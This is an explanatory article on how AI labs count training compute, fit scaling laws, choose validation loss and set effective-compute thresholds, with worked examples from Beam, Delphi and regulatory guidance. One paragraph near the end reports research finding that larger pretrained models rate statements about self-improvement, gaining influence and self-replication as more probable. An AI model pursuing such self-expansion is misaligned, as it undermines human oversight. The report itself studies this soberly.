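# How AI labs measure effective compute and predict capability from training loss

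## What effective compute is and why labs predict from loss

Effective compute measures the result of an AI training run by how much computation an older, fixed training method would need to produce an equally good model. Labs usually judge how good a model is by its loss, which is its prediction error on text. If a lab finds a better method that reaches the same loss with a third of the computation the older method needs, the run's effective compute is three times the computation it used. AI companies use effective compute to compare training methods, and they use the underlying curves of loss against computation to forecast how good a larger model will be before paying to train it.

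### Tokens, parameters and FLOP

A large language model produces text by predicting one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), written for Congress, gives the example of "unbelievable", which may break into "un", "believe" and "able". Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Pretraining, the main stage of training, repeats this process over trillions of tokens. Later stages, such as reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, are called post-training.

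For a sense of size, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, an openly released model with 501.3 billion parameters. It uses 23.4 billion of them for each token and was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens.

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb, which *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) restates, is that training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. For Beam, that comes to roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, counting only the parameters in use for each token. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A FLOP count leaves out time, money and electricity, which can differ greatly between two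 labs doing the same arithmetic. Lu argues for keeping these separate from the count, since otherwise every gain in hardware would change what "compute" means.

### Loss

Loss measures how badly the model predicted. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 2 bits on it, because 0.25 is one half multiplied by itself twice. A probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit, 0.125 costs 3 bits, and complete certainty in the right token costs nothing. Cross-entropy loss is the average over all the tokens in a text. If the right tokens in a four-token text got probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.125, the individual losses are 1, 2, 2 and 3 bits and the average is 2. Such a model is about as unsure, on average,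 as somebody choosing among four equally likely options. (Many papers use natural logarithms instead, in which case 2 bits becomes about 1.39.)

Labs measure loss on a validation set, which is text they keep out of training so that a model can't do well by memorizing it. They often divide the total loss by the number of bytes rather than tokens, because models split text into tokens differently. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the AI company Magic, reports that the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, had a loss of 0.202 bits per byte on private computer code and 0.404 on recent research papers, since scientific prose is less predictable than code.

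No model can bring the loss to zero, because earlier text doesn't fully determine what comes next. After "my favourite colour is", for example, several continuations are reasonable, and no amount of training would let a model predict with certainty which one the writer chose.

### Scaling laws

Loss falls as training compute grows, and it falls in a regular way. A scaling law is a curve that describes this regularity. In sketch form,

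$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E is the irreducible loss, the floor that the curve approaches but does not reach. Researchers estimate E, A and α from training runs they have already done.

Suppose the floor is 1 bit, a model trained with one unit of compute has a loss of 2 bits, and every tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the remaining distance to the floor. The loss is then 1.8 bits at 10 units, 1.64 at 100 and 1.51 at 1,000. Each step uses ten times as much compute as the one before and lowers the loss by less.

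Real curves can be even flatter. With an exponent of 0.063, which Lu uses as an illustration, reducing the distance to the floor by 1 per cent requires about 17 per cent more compute, and halving it requires about 60,000 times as much. Small differences in loss can therefore correspond to large sums of money, which is a good reason to convert them into compute.

A scaling law summarizes measurements made with a particular training recipe, meaning the architecture, the data mixture, and the optimizer and its settings. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) notes that a lab that adjusts its settings wrongly as models grow will get a worse curve. A poor curve may therefore reflect poor tuning rather than a poor architecture.

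### Why loss rather than test scores

Labs steer pretraining largely by loss, which can be expressed in bits per byte, even though standardized tests, or benchmarks, come closer to measuring what customers care about, such as whether a model can fix a bug or read a contract. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) explains the practical reasons for this in some detail.

Labs predict from loss partly because measuring it takes less compute than getting a score on a hard benchmark. A lab measures loss by running the model once over existing text. For a hard benchmark, the model has to write out an answer, often after long reasoning, and sometimes a second model has to grade it.

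Benchmark scores also depend on things that have little to do with knowledge. A multiple-choice exam requires the skill of answering multiple-choice questions, which Microsoft AI observes typically appears only at surprisingly large scale. A small model may have learned the relevant fact and still score no better than random guessing. Formatting can matter too. One mathematics benchmark requires the answer inside a particular typesetting command. One programming benchmark mixes Windows and Unix line breaks, and small formatting differences of this kind in the training data can change how a model responds. Loss is more robust because the model sees the correct preceding text at every step, so an early mistake does not ruin everything after it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a related reason, which is that loss tends to be less noisy than other measures across different amounts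 of training compute.

All this matters most for small models, which forecasts have to start from. A drawback of loss is that it averages over all tokens equally, so a comma counts as much as the one token that carries the answer to a question.

### Effective compute and the compute multiplier

Suppose a lab has fitted a scaling law to a baseline recipe. It then trains a model with a new recipe, using 1 unit of compute, and measures the loss. The scaling law predicts that the baseline recipe would need 3 units to reach the same loss, so the new run's effective compute is 3 units. Its compute multiplier, which is effective compute divided by the compute actually used, is 3.

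Labs use different names for the same ratio. Reflection AI calls it "compute efficiency", Microsoft AI "efficiency gain" and Magic "effective-compute multiplier". A value of 1.3 means the baseline would need 30 per cent more compute to get the same result. A value below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

A multiplier of 3 is equivalent to tripling the compute, which, with the exponent from Lu's illustration, reduces the gap between the loss and its floor by only about 7 per cent. It does not mean that the model is three times as capable or that its loss is a third as high.

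*On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains the idea in dollars. If a model that costs $10 million solves 40 per cent of some set of coding tasks, a twofold multiplier means that a $5 million model can solve the same 40 per cent. He says frontier companies often find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes 2, and occasionally 10. His version is looser than the one above because it holds a test score constant rather than a loss, and it includes better use of the hardware.

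Which of two architectures looks more efficient can depend on whether a lab counts FLOP or training time. Microsoft AI compared its chosen architecture with a more conventional layout. The conventional layout had a multiplier of 1.03 when the company counted FLOP, a slight gain, but 0.82 when it counted training time on its own machines, a clear loss. The company kept its own design.

The choice of test text matters at least as much. Magic puts its recipe at 120 times the efficiency of DeepSeek V4 Pro's on computer science papers and 21 times on mathematics papers, with the same two recipes in both comparisons. So other people can't really use a multiplier unless they know its baseline, how it counts the resources used, and what text it was tested on.

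### Three decisions that rest on these measures

Labs most often use the multiplier to decide which changes to a training recipe to keep. Reflection AI tests each proposed change on a scaling ladder, a series of increasingly large models from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. It accepts a change if the multiplier is reliably above 1 across model sizes and neither training stability nor benchmark results suffer. It treats gains under 5 per cent as noise.

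Labs need a ladder of training runs at increasing scale because gains at small scale often do not last. Microsoft AI warns that the apparent benefit of a new idea or dataset tends to shrink as compute grows. A 1.1x gain that holds at larger scales is therefore worth more to a lab than a 1.5x gain that fades. Magic found that many changes that improve tiny models do not help big ones, so it trains three models across a hundredfold range of compute before judging a change.

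Four changes with multipliers of 1.2 each would together give a multiplier of about 2, provided they do not interfere with one another. To check for interference, Reflection AI periodically bundles many proposals and trains the next-largest model with all of them.

A second decision is whether to commit to an expensive run. Beam's pretraining occupied 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for just under four weeks, and no lab can repeat a run like that a dozen times to find the best settings. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes the alternative, which is to fit a scaling law to many small, cheap runs and forecast the loss of the large one before spending the money. OpenAI made the approach famous with GPT-4, whose final loss it predicted accurately from models that used at most a thousandth of the compute. It made that prediction shortly after the run began,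 without looking at partial results, so in that case the forecast helped build confidence in a run already under way. A lab can also use the curve to detect problems, since a loss well above the forecast suggests a bug or a bad setting.

The third decision is when to test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as help with making biological weapons. These tests take time and expert labour, so a company needs a rule for when to run them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) included a fourfold rise in effective compute since the last fully tested model as one of its triggers. A rule based on raw compute would miss gains in training efficiency. For example, a model trained with twice the FLOP on a recipe twice as efficient has four times the effective compute. Anthropic has since replaced that version, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect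 in July 2026.

Choosing between two recipes by their loss assumes only that lower loss is better, other things being equal. Using loss as a safety trigger requires the much stronger assumption that it tracks dangerous ability.

### From compute to ability

Predicting a model's real-world ability from its training compute takes three steps: predicting loss from compute, benchmark scores from loss, and real-world ability from benchmark scores. Each step is a separate empirical claim that needs its own evidence.

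Predicting loss from compute is the best-supported step. The evidence includes GPT-4 and Beam. Reflection AI reports that Beam's final loss matched a curve spanning four orders of magnitude in compute. Even this step holds only for a fixed training recipe that the lab scales up competently.

The evidence that loss predicts benchmark scores is mixed. OpenAI forecast how often GPT-4 would pass a set of programming problems and was accurate on most of them, but it had to leave out the 15 hardest, and GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group. Loss is a less reliable guide when comparing models from different labs. On worked solutions to private mathematics problems, Magic measured a lower loss for the base model of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra (0.619 bits per byte) than for that of DeepSeek V4 Pro (0.678). But on a private set of competition problems, the finished Nemotron model solved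 27 per cent and the finished DeepSeek model solved 65 per cent. Magic suspects that Nvidia's post-training was weaker. That seems plausible, and if it is right, loss after pretraining could not have predicted which finished model would score higher.

The last step is the least certain. USCC cautions that benchmarks can overstate performance when they are narrow, flawed or easy to game. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict usefulness or risk. Amodei bases much of his argument about DeepSeek on scaling curves but concedes that they are a crude average. He adds that the scaling numbers do not reflect some of what he considers his own company's main strengths, including how its model Claude deals with people.

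## Counting the compute used in training

An error in counting a lab's training compute causes an error in the compute multipliers calculated from it. Labs can calculate training compute from the model's design and the amount of training text, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. When a lab publishes enough detail, outsiders can use both methods and compare the results.

### Six operations per parameter per token

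Counting from the design relies on the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token, or

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A token that the model sees twice counts twice.

The 6 comes from the arithmetic a model does. Nearly all the parameters sit in large grids of numbers called weight matrices. When a token passes through the model, the chip multiplies each parameter in these matrices by one incoming number and adds the product to a running total. The forward pass, which produces the prediction, therefore takes 2 operations per parameter per token.

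For each matrix, the backward pass then calculates how the loss would change if the parameters changed, which the optimizer uses to improve them, and how the loss would change if the incoming numbers changed, which the layer before needs for its own calculation. Each of these is a matrix multiplication as large as the forward one, so the backward pass takes 4 operations per parameter per token, and the two passes together take 6. The optimizer's own arithmetic adds almost nothing because it runs once per batch, which for Beam was about 50 million tokens.

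The largest omission is usually attention, the mechanism by which a token draws on the tokens before it. Comparing two tokens uses no parameters, so 6ND leaves out this work, which grows with the length of the text. Let d be the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent a token. For each earlier token, a layer does about 4d operations in the forward pass and 8d in the backward pass. In a context of T tokens, a token has T/2 others before it on average, which makes 6dT operations per layer. A conventional layer has about 12d² parameters, so everything else takes about 72d² operations per token. Attention therefore adds a fraction T/(12d) to the count. For a model with a width of 5,000, attention would take as many operations as everything else at a context of 60,000 tokens.

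Labs can reduce the compute used for attention. In Beam, five out of every six layers limit attention to the previous 512 tokens, and no token attends to a different document in the same training sequence. Reflection AI estimates that attention accounts for about 2 per cent of Beam's pretraining compute and leaves it out of the total.

Including the input embedding in N causes an error in the other direction, making the compute estimate too high. The input embedding is a table with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model looks up a row instead of multiplying by the whole table, so these parameters add almost no arithmetic. The model does multiply by the whole output table, which turns its final numbers into a score for every possible next token, so that table's parameters belong in N.

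To save memory, a lab can discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. Doing this throughout the model raises the total from 6 to 8 operations per parameter per token. Labs normally leave this recomputation out of training compute also, because it does not improve the model.

A small open model shows how much the omissions can matter. Marin, an open research project, trained the Delphi models to test forecasts from scaling laws. One of them has 6.70 billion parameters and was trained on 6.96 billion tokens, so 6ND gives 2.80 × 10^20 FLOP. The model card lists 3 × 10^20, which is 7 per cent more. Removing the input embedding (0.43 billion parameters) lowers the estimate to 2.62 × 10^20. Then adding attention, as if every token attended to all 4,096 positions in the context, raises it to 3.00 × 10^20. Marin may well have counted this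 way, but the card doesn't explain the difference.

### Which parameters to include

Researchers have never settled on one definition of N, the parameter count. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) left out the embeddings, while Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) counted all the parameters. DeepSeek (2024) replaced N with the number of operations per token, including attention but excluding the vocabulary tables. These choices give noticeably different compute totals for the same Delphi model.

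| What the count includes | Delphi's training compute (10^20 FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Layers only (Kaplan) | 2.44 |
| All parameters (Hoffmann) | 2.80 |
| Layers and attention (DeepSeek) | 2.82 |
| Layers, attention and output table | 3.00 |

The highest figure is 23 per cent above the lowest. The spread is much larger for small models, because the vocabulary tables shrink more slowly than the layers do. A model with Delphi's vocabulary and layer proportions but only 8 layers and a width of 512 would have about 34 million parameters in its layers and 131 million in its two vocabulary tables, so N could differ almost fivefold depending on whether it includes the tables.

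Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a lab with more compute should increase model size much faster than data, while Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that traced the disagreement to several choices of method, including whether to count embeddings, the learning-rate warm-up, and how carefully the researchers tuned each model size.

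Lourie and colleagues also tested how much the definition matters by itself. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked them on models of up to 268 million. They tried six definitions, which either included or excluded attention and counted neither, one or both of the vocabulary tables. All six gave a reasonable scaling law, and thorough tuning of the training settings mattered far more than the choice of definition. They prefer the definition in the last row of the table because it follows the actual operations per token most closely.

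So a lab can choose any sensible definition as long as it applies it consistently. A curve fitted under one definition can give wrong predictions if someone plugs in a parameter count from another. The six laws all fit reasonably well, but their coefficients are not interchangeable.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. In Beam, 49 of the 52 layers have 256 experts each, and the router selects 8 per layer. The other 248 are not used for that token, so N in the formula has to be the number of active parameters, which is 23.4 billion for Beam.

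On that basis, a more exact figure for the rough Beam total given earlier is 3.34 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 501.3 billion parameters would give 7.2 × 10^25, about 21 times as much, because it would count operations that never took place. The idle experts still take up memory, and moving tokens between experts on different chips takes time, but neither adds to the FLOP count.

"Active parameters" can be counted in different ways. Beam's 23.4 billion includes an input embedding of 0.78 billion, which Reflection AI excludes when it calculates how efficiently its chips ran. Without the embedding, the compute estimate is 3.23 × 10^24.

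### Counting from the chips

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilization}$$

Peak speed is the most operations a chip could do per second under ideal conditions. Utilization is the share of that peak that went into useful model arithmetic. It is well below 100 per cent because chips wait for data, memory and each other.

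The right peak speed to use depends on the number format, because chips work faster with less precise numbers. Manufacturers also often advertise a "sparse" speed, which assumes that the chip can skip a fixed pattern of zeros. Ordinary training is dense, so it doesn't get this speedup. Reflection AI trained Beam mostly in BF16, a 16-bit format. NVIDIA lists 360 petaFLOP per second in BF16 for a rack of 72 GB300 chips, or 5,000 teraFLOP per second per chip (a teraFLOP is 10^12 operations and a petaFLOP 10^15). *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) explains that the same figure for the older GB200 rack is sparse and that the dense speed is half that, or 2,500 teraFLOP per second per chip. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) also halves NVIDIA's published BF16 speeds for B200 and B300 systems.

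Reflection AI, however, uses 2,250, which it gives as the dense peak of a version called the B300 Max-Q. Any check on Beam has to use the same number, because the 21 per cent utilization is a share of that peak. Using 2,500 instead would inflate the answer by 11 per cent.

Pretraining took 21.9 days on 6,144 chips. At full speed, the chips would have done 2.6 × 10^25 operations in that time. Multiplying by the headline utilization of 21 per cent gives 5.5 × 10^24 operations, which is 64 per cent above the figure from 6ND.

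Most of that excess comes from interruptions to the run. The 21 per cent figure applies only to steady running, but the run stopped and recovered 103 times, and after a typical restart the chips took 34 minutes to return to 90 per cent of their normal speed. Average utilization, including those slow periods, was 18 per cent. Only 77 per cent of the elapsed time went into training steps that contributed to the final model, and the rest went on failures, restarts and repeated work. Applying both corrections gives 3.63 × 10^24.

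The hardware estimate is still 8.5 per cent above 6ND, or 12 per cent if the input embedding is left out of both. Rounding in the 18 per cent could account for up to 3 points of the gap. Reflection AI also used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days. If the 77 per cent applied only to the remaining 20.2 days, the hardware estimate would fall to 3.34 × 10^24 and match 6ND almost exactly. But Reflection AI describes the 77 per cent as covering all 21.9 days and does not reconcile the two totals, so the gap is unexplained.

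The check is only partly independent because both estimates assume 6 operations per active parameter per token. Reflection AI calculates utilization by multiplying that figure by the tokens processed per second and dividing by the peak, so an error in the 6 would appear in both estimates. The comparison does test whether the reported run time, downtime, utilization and token count are consistent with each other, and for Beam they roughly are.

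Outsiders have no utilization figure for most models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training runs, had estimates for only 22 of the models in one analysis of compute growth. A guess can be badly off. Somebody who assumed 50 per cent for a run that achieved 21 would overstate its compute by a factor of 2.4. Utilization can also change during training. Beam's fell to a median of 13.7 per cent in a later training stage with contexts of 32,000 tokens, and to 7.7 per cent at 512,000. Some of that fall may occur because the company's formula doesn't count attention work.

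### What regulators and companies agree to count

Neither method specifies which computation counts as "training". This matters legally because the EU's AI Act uses a compute threshold to identify models that may pose systemic risks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how companies should count training compute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include large AI developers, gives its own recommendations in an *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute.

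| Item | EU guidelines | Forum guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Include | No explicit rule |
| Synthetic data | Include if private, with discarded samples; may omit if public | No explicit rule |
| Discarded work | May omit exploratory research and failed synthetic-data experiments | Omit discarded versions and branches |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | May omit | No explicit rule |
| Recomputation | May omit | Omit |
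| Low-precision operations | Count the same as any other | Count the same as any other |
| Error allowed | 30 per cent of the reported estimate | Approximations that together change the total by less than 5 per cent |

The EU's broad count, which includes compute used for fine-tuning and synthetic data, applies when a company assesses whether its model belongs in the systemic-risk class. For other general-purpose models, the European Commission asks only for the compute that contributed directly to parameter updates.

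Generating synthetic data, which is training text written by a model, can greatly increase the total. The Commission gives the example of a company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and says the company must count the compute used to generate all 100. Generating a token takes one forward pass, or 2 operations per parameter, while training on it takes 6. If the model writing the samples is the same size as the one being trained, and the samples are of equal length, generation takes 200 units of compute and training takes 60, so generation accounts for more than three-quarters of the total. The company could leave out the 200 units if the samples were publicly accessible. The Commission allows this because public synthetic data may be impossible to distinguish from other public text.

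Generating synthetic data usually takes a smaller share of compute in practice. Epoch AI, writing with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, estimates that it took about 25 per cent of the pretraining compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4, and calls that a relatively extreme case. Epoch AI's own estimates of training compute exclude it, so they are not directly comparable with a total under the EU rules.

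Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one, leaves more compute uncounted. The EU guidelines let a company omit the compute that trained the larger model. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with about 3 per cent of the original training compute. The guidelines also let a company omit the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

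The EU allows a 30 per cent margin of error on the whole estimate and requires companies to document their assumptions. The Forum's 5 per cent allowance limits what a company may leave out for convenience, such as Beam's attention. All four totals for the Delphi model fall within 30 per cent of one another, but a company following the Forum's limit could not treat them as equivalent.

Both bodies accept the hardware method. The Forum describes it as chip-days multiplied by peak speed, without mentioning utilization, and suggests it for initial assessments. For Beam, that would give 2.6 × 10^25, nearly eight times the 6ND figure. The figure is still useful as an upper limit, because a run that would stay under a threshold at full speed also stays under it at 18 per cent of that speed.

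The Commission also endorses 6ND for "large" dense models, but its definition of large appears to contain an error. A footnote says that the number of parameters should be well above one-twelfth of the context length. Any language model would meet this condition, since one-twelfth of even a million-token context is only about 83,000. The attention arithmetic above shows that the model's width, rather than its parameter count, should be well above one-twelfth of the context length. A long-context model can easily fail to meet that condition.

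A 30 per cent margin of error may be tolerable for deciding whether a model is near a legal threshold, but it is too wide for comparing training recipes, where a multiplier of 1.2 counts as a useful gain. Much of the error cancels when one lab compares a new recipe with its baseline, because the lab counts compute the same way for both. The error may not cancel between labs, so a difference in counting rules can look like a difference in efficiency.

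## Choosing which loss to measure

To fit a scaling law, a lab needs the total compute and the loss for each training run. The loss depends on which text the lab tests on, whether the model has seen that text before, and the unit of measurement. A poor choice can make the worse of two training recipes look better.

### Training loss and validation loss

Labs get the training loss without extra computation. At each step, the model predicts a batch of text before the optimizer adjusts the parameters, so if the text is new, the loss on that batch measures how well the model predicts unseen text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) fitted its scaling laws to training loss for this reason. Its corpus held more text than any of the runs used, so no model saw the same text twice. The training loss, smoothed to even out easy and hard batches,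 was therefore an unbiased estimate of the loss on unseen text.

Training loss is measured only on the training mixture. A lab that adds code will usually see a lower loss even if the model has not improved, because code is easier to predict than prose. To compare data mixtures, a lab needs to measure each model's loss on a fixed validation set.

Training loss and validation loss diverge when a lab repeats its training text. By the second pass, or epoch, the model has already adjusted its parameters to fit the text, so the training loss partly reflects memorization. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained small models repeatedly on between 10 million and 100 million tokens of web text. The training loss kept falling, but the validation loss reached its lowest point after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then rose, so the training loss alone would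 not have shown that the models were getting worse. Larger models reached their low point in fewer epochs.

A few epochs do much less damage. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) compared two training runs of a model with 8.7 billion parameters, one on 178 billion tokens seen once and the other on 44 billion tokens seen four times. The second run's final validation loss was only 0.5 per cent higher.

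Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured repeated tokens against fresh ones. In models of 23 million to 361 million parameters, a token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The cost of repetition depended mainly on

$$z = (R-1)\,\frac{N}{U}$$

where R is the number of epochs, N is the total number of parameters and U is the number of unique tokens. Compared with an equally long run on fresh text, repetition raised the loss by about 0.02 × z^1.07 bits per byte. A model with 20 unique tokens per parameter and four epochs has a z of 0.15 and a penalty of about 0.003. With only 2 unique tokens per parameter, the penalty is about 0.03.

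The training recipe also affects the loss. Chai and Xiong found that showing a model each portion of the text several times in a row, instead of spreading the repeats out, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* reports that strong weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, cut the fitted overfitting penalty by about 70 per cent.

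### Giving small models the same repetition

Beam's training text averaged 1.73 epochs, but Reflection AI repeated some sources much more than others.

| Source | Unique tokens (trillions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Average epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English web | 5.52 | 8.33 | 1.51 |
| Multilingual web | 1.67 | 1.19 | 0.71 |
| Code | 3.65 | 8.44 | 2.32 |
| Science and mathematics | 2.69 | 5.68 | 2.11 |
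| Other | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.77 |
| Total | 13.73 | 23.80 | 1.73 |

Repeating data at the average rate probably did almost no harm. Chai and Xiong's formula gives a penalty of about 0.0004 bits per byte, even when all of Beam's parameters are counted and not just the active ones. That estimate is good only if the formula holds for a mixture-of-experts model so much larger than the ones they tested. But some individual datasets were repeated many times, and the company had to decide which ones were worth repeating that much.

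Small models can give the wrong answer to that question. Suppose a small model on the scaling ladder trains on 238 billion tokens, 1 per cent as many as Beam. If it can draw on the full 13.7 trillion tokens, it will rarely repeat any text. A small, very clean dataset will then look excellent because the small model never exhausts it, but the full run would have to repeat it many times.

Reflection AI's solution, which it calls data-limited subsampling, shrinks each source in proportion to the length of the training run. In the example, the small model would get 36.5 billion unique tokens of code and train on 84.4 billion, which is 2.32 epochs, the same as Beam. The procedure selects whole documents and nests the selections, so a larger model's data contains everything in a smaller model's data.

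The company also trains every model on the ladder with the same number of tokens per active parameter. Since the number of epochs is also equal, z is the same at every size, as long as N counts active parameters. Under Chai and Xiong's formula, repetition should then raise the loss of small and large models by about the same amount.

The best amount of text to keep grew with scale. Reflection AI sorted its English web text into twenty quality bands and tested how many to keep, repeating the text more often when it kept fewer bands. The top three bands worked best for the smallest models and the top six for the largest ones tested. For Beam, whose training run was far longer than any of these tests, the company kept nine, three times as many as were best for the smallest models.

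### From nats per token to bits per byte

Loss per token is not comparable between models with different tokenizers. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually cuts text into fewer, longer pieces, and a longer piece is harder to predict because it contains more text. Bits per byte avoids this, because a text's length in bytes doesn't depend on the tokenizer:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{nats per token}}{\ln 2} \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}}$$

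Loss is measured in nats when it is computed with the natural logarithm. Suppose model A's tokenizer splits a 1,000,000-byte validation text into 250,000 tokens, and the model's loss is 2.0 nats per token.

1. The total loss is 2.0 × 250,000 = 500,000 nats.
2. Dividing by ln 2, which is about 0.693, gives 721,000 bits.
3. Dividing by 1,000,000 bytes gives 0.721 bits per byte.

Model B's tokenizer splits the same text into 200,000 tokens, and its loss is 2.4 nats per token. Its total loss is 480,000 nats, or 692,000 bits, which is 0.692 bits per byte. Although Model B's loss is 20 per cent higher per token, it predicts this text better because its loss is 4 per cent lower per byte.

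Dividing by bytes solves only part of the problem, according to *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), which recommends using the same vocabulary for every model where possible. A model can usually spell the same word with several sequences of tokens, but the loss counts only the probability of the sequence its tokenizer produces. The amount of text in a byte also varies by language. In the most common encoding, a Chinese character takes three bytes and an unaccented English letter takes one, so bits per byte can't show whether a model is better at Chinese or English.

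The unit matters less within one family of models. The Delphi models all use the Llama 3 tokenizer. *Meta Models* (2026) tests ways of forecasting their losses and gives the errors in nats. Reflection AI compares Beam with other companies' models and uses bits per byte.

### Web text, code and weighted mixes

A change to a training recipe can improve a model on only some kinds of text. When Reflection AI trained its own classifier to pick out good English web pages, the compute multiplier over a widely used open classifier was 1.35 on general web text. The company also measured loss on code and scientific text as a control, expecting little change because only the English web data differed. If that expectation was right, a lab that tested only on code would have missed the improvement.

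Which training recipe looks better can depend on the test text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* compared configurations on held-out web text and on text from 19 language-understanding benchmarks. With 500 million unique tokens and 10^19 FLOP, a 550-million-parameter model trained for six epochs did better on the web text than a 390-million-parameter one trained for eight. On the benchmark text, the smaller model was slightly ahead, at 1.35 bits per byte against 1.36. The same reversal occurred with twice the compute. The differences on the benchmark text were only 0.01 and 0.02 bits per byte, so they may be noise, but labs often have to choose between recipes on margins of about that size.

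A lab can combine several losses into a weighted average, but it has to set the weights according to what it wants the model to do. Suppose a new recipe lowers the loss on web text by 0.02 bits per byte and raises the loss on code by 0.01. With equal weights, the average falls by 0.005 and the lab adopts the recipe. If code gets 70 per cent of the weight, the average rises by 0.001 and the lab rejects it. Reflection AI fits a separate curve to each validation set, which at least keeps such trade-offs visible.

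Paloma, a benchmark from Magnusson and colleagues, takes the broad approach, covering 546 domains of English and code from 16 sources, including Wikipedia topics, academic fields, programming languages and Reddit forums. They built it because a single validation set can hide large differences. One model had a perplexity of 14 on one collection of academic papers and 391,171 on another that covered overlapping material. (Perplexity is the number of equally likely options that would leave a model as unsure as it is, so these figures correspond to 3.8 and 18.6 bits per token.) Magnusson and colleagues warn that such gaps can come from how the compilers processed the documents rather than from the papers' content. They also found that a small number of very common strings account for most of the loss, so a lower average loss may largely reflect better prediction of ordinary words.

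*Meta Models* records that Marin forecast Delphi's Paloma macro average loss, which gives each component equal weight, however much text it contains. If the components are the 16 sources, three collections from fringe online communities, including 4chan, make up almost a fifth of the average, and the programming-language collection makes up a sixteenth. The average is a reasonable test of general prediction but a weak test of coding ability. Reflection AI, which built Beam largely for coding, measured loss on its own code and web sets. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss on its internal codebase.

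### Texts that improve at different rates

The choice of text would matter less if a larger model improved on everything at the same rate. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, tested this with 255 models, 85 on each of three training datasets, using between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP per model. They divided the loss on one kind of text by the loss on a baseline text and fitted

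$$G(C) = \gamma\,C^{\Delta\beta}$$

where C is training compute, γ sets the initial gap and Δβ is the difference between the two rates of improvement. If the model starts out worse on the first text, a negative Δβ means that the gap closes as compute grows, and a positive one means that it widens.

Held and colleagues measured loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many fields, and found that the gaps between academic subjects narrowed as compute increased. Among models trained on openly licensed text, performance on the humanities was 29 per cent behind science and mathematics at 10^18 FLOP, but every subject group was within 5 per cent by 10^20.

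Regional varieties of written English responded differently to increased compute. For each tenfold increase, the gap with US English narrowed by 0.3 to 0.5 per cent for Canadian English, stayed about the same for Singaporean English, and widened by 0.3 to 0.8 per cent for Nigerian English. In one of the three datasets, models were slightly worse on Singaporean than on Nigerian English until about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, when the order reversed. The varieties that improved fastest tended to come from countries with more English speakers online. Increasing model size shifted the gaps, but training a small model on more data left them nearly unchanged.

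Held and colleagues also measured the probability that models assigned to statements expressing risky AI behaviour. Statements about self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication became more probable with scale, while those about scheming or resisting correction mostly did not. These results concern the probability a pretrained model assigns to sentences, which is very different from how a finished model would behave.

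These trends may not continue at the scale of current models. Beam used about 33,000 times as much compute as the largest of the 255 models. The formula also has no term for irreducible loss. If two texts have different irreducible losses, the ratio between their losses must eventually level off, whatever the trend among small models.

### Contamination and private text

A validation loss is misleading if the test text has leaked into the training data, because the model may have memorized it. Leaks are hard to avoid because people copy web pages and code files from site to site.

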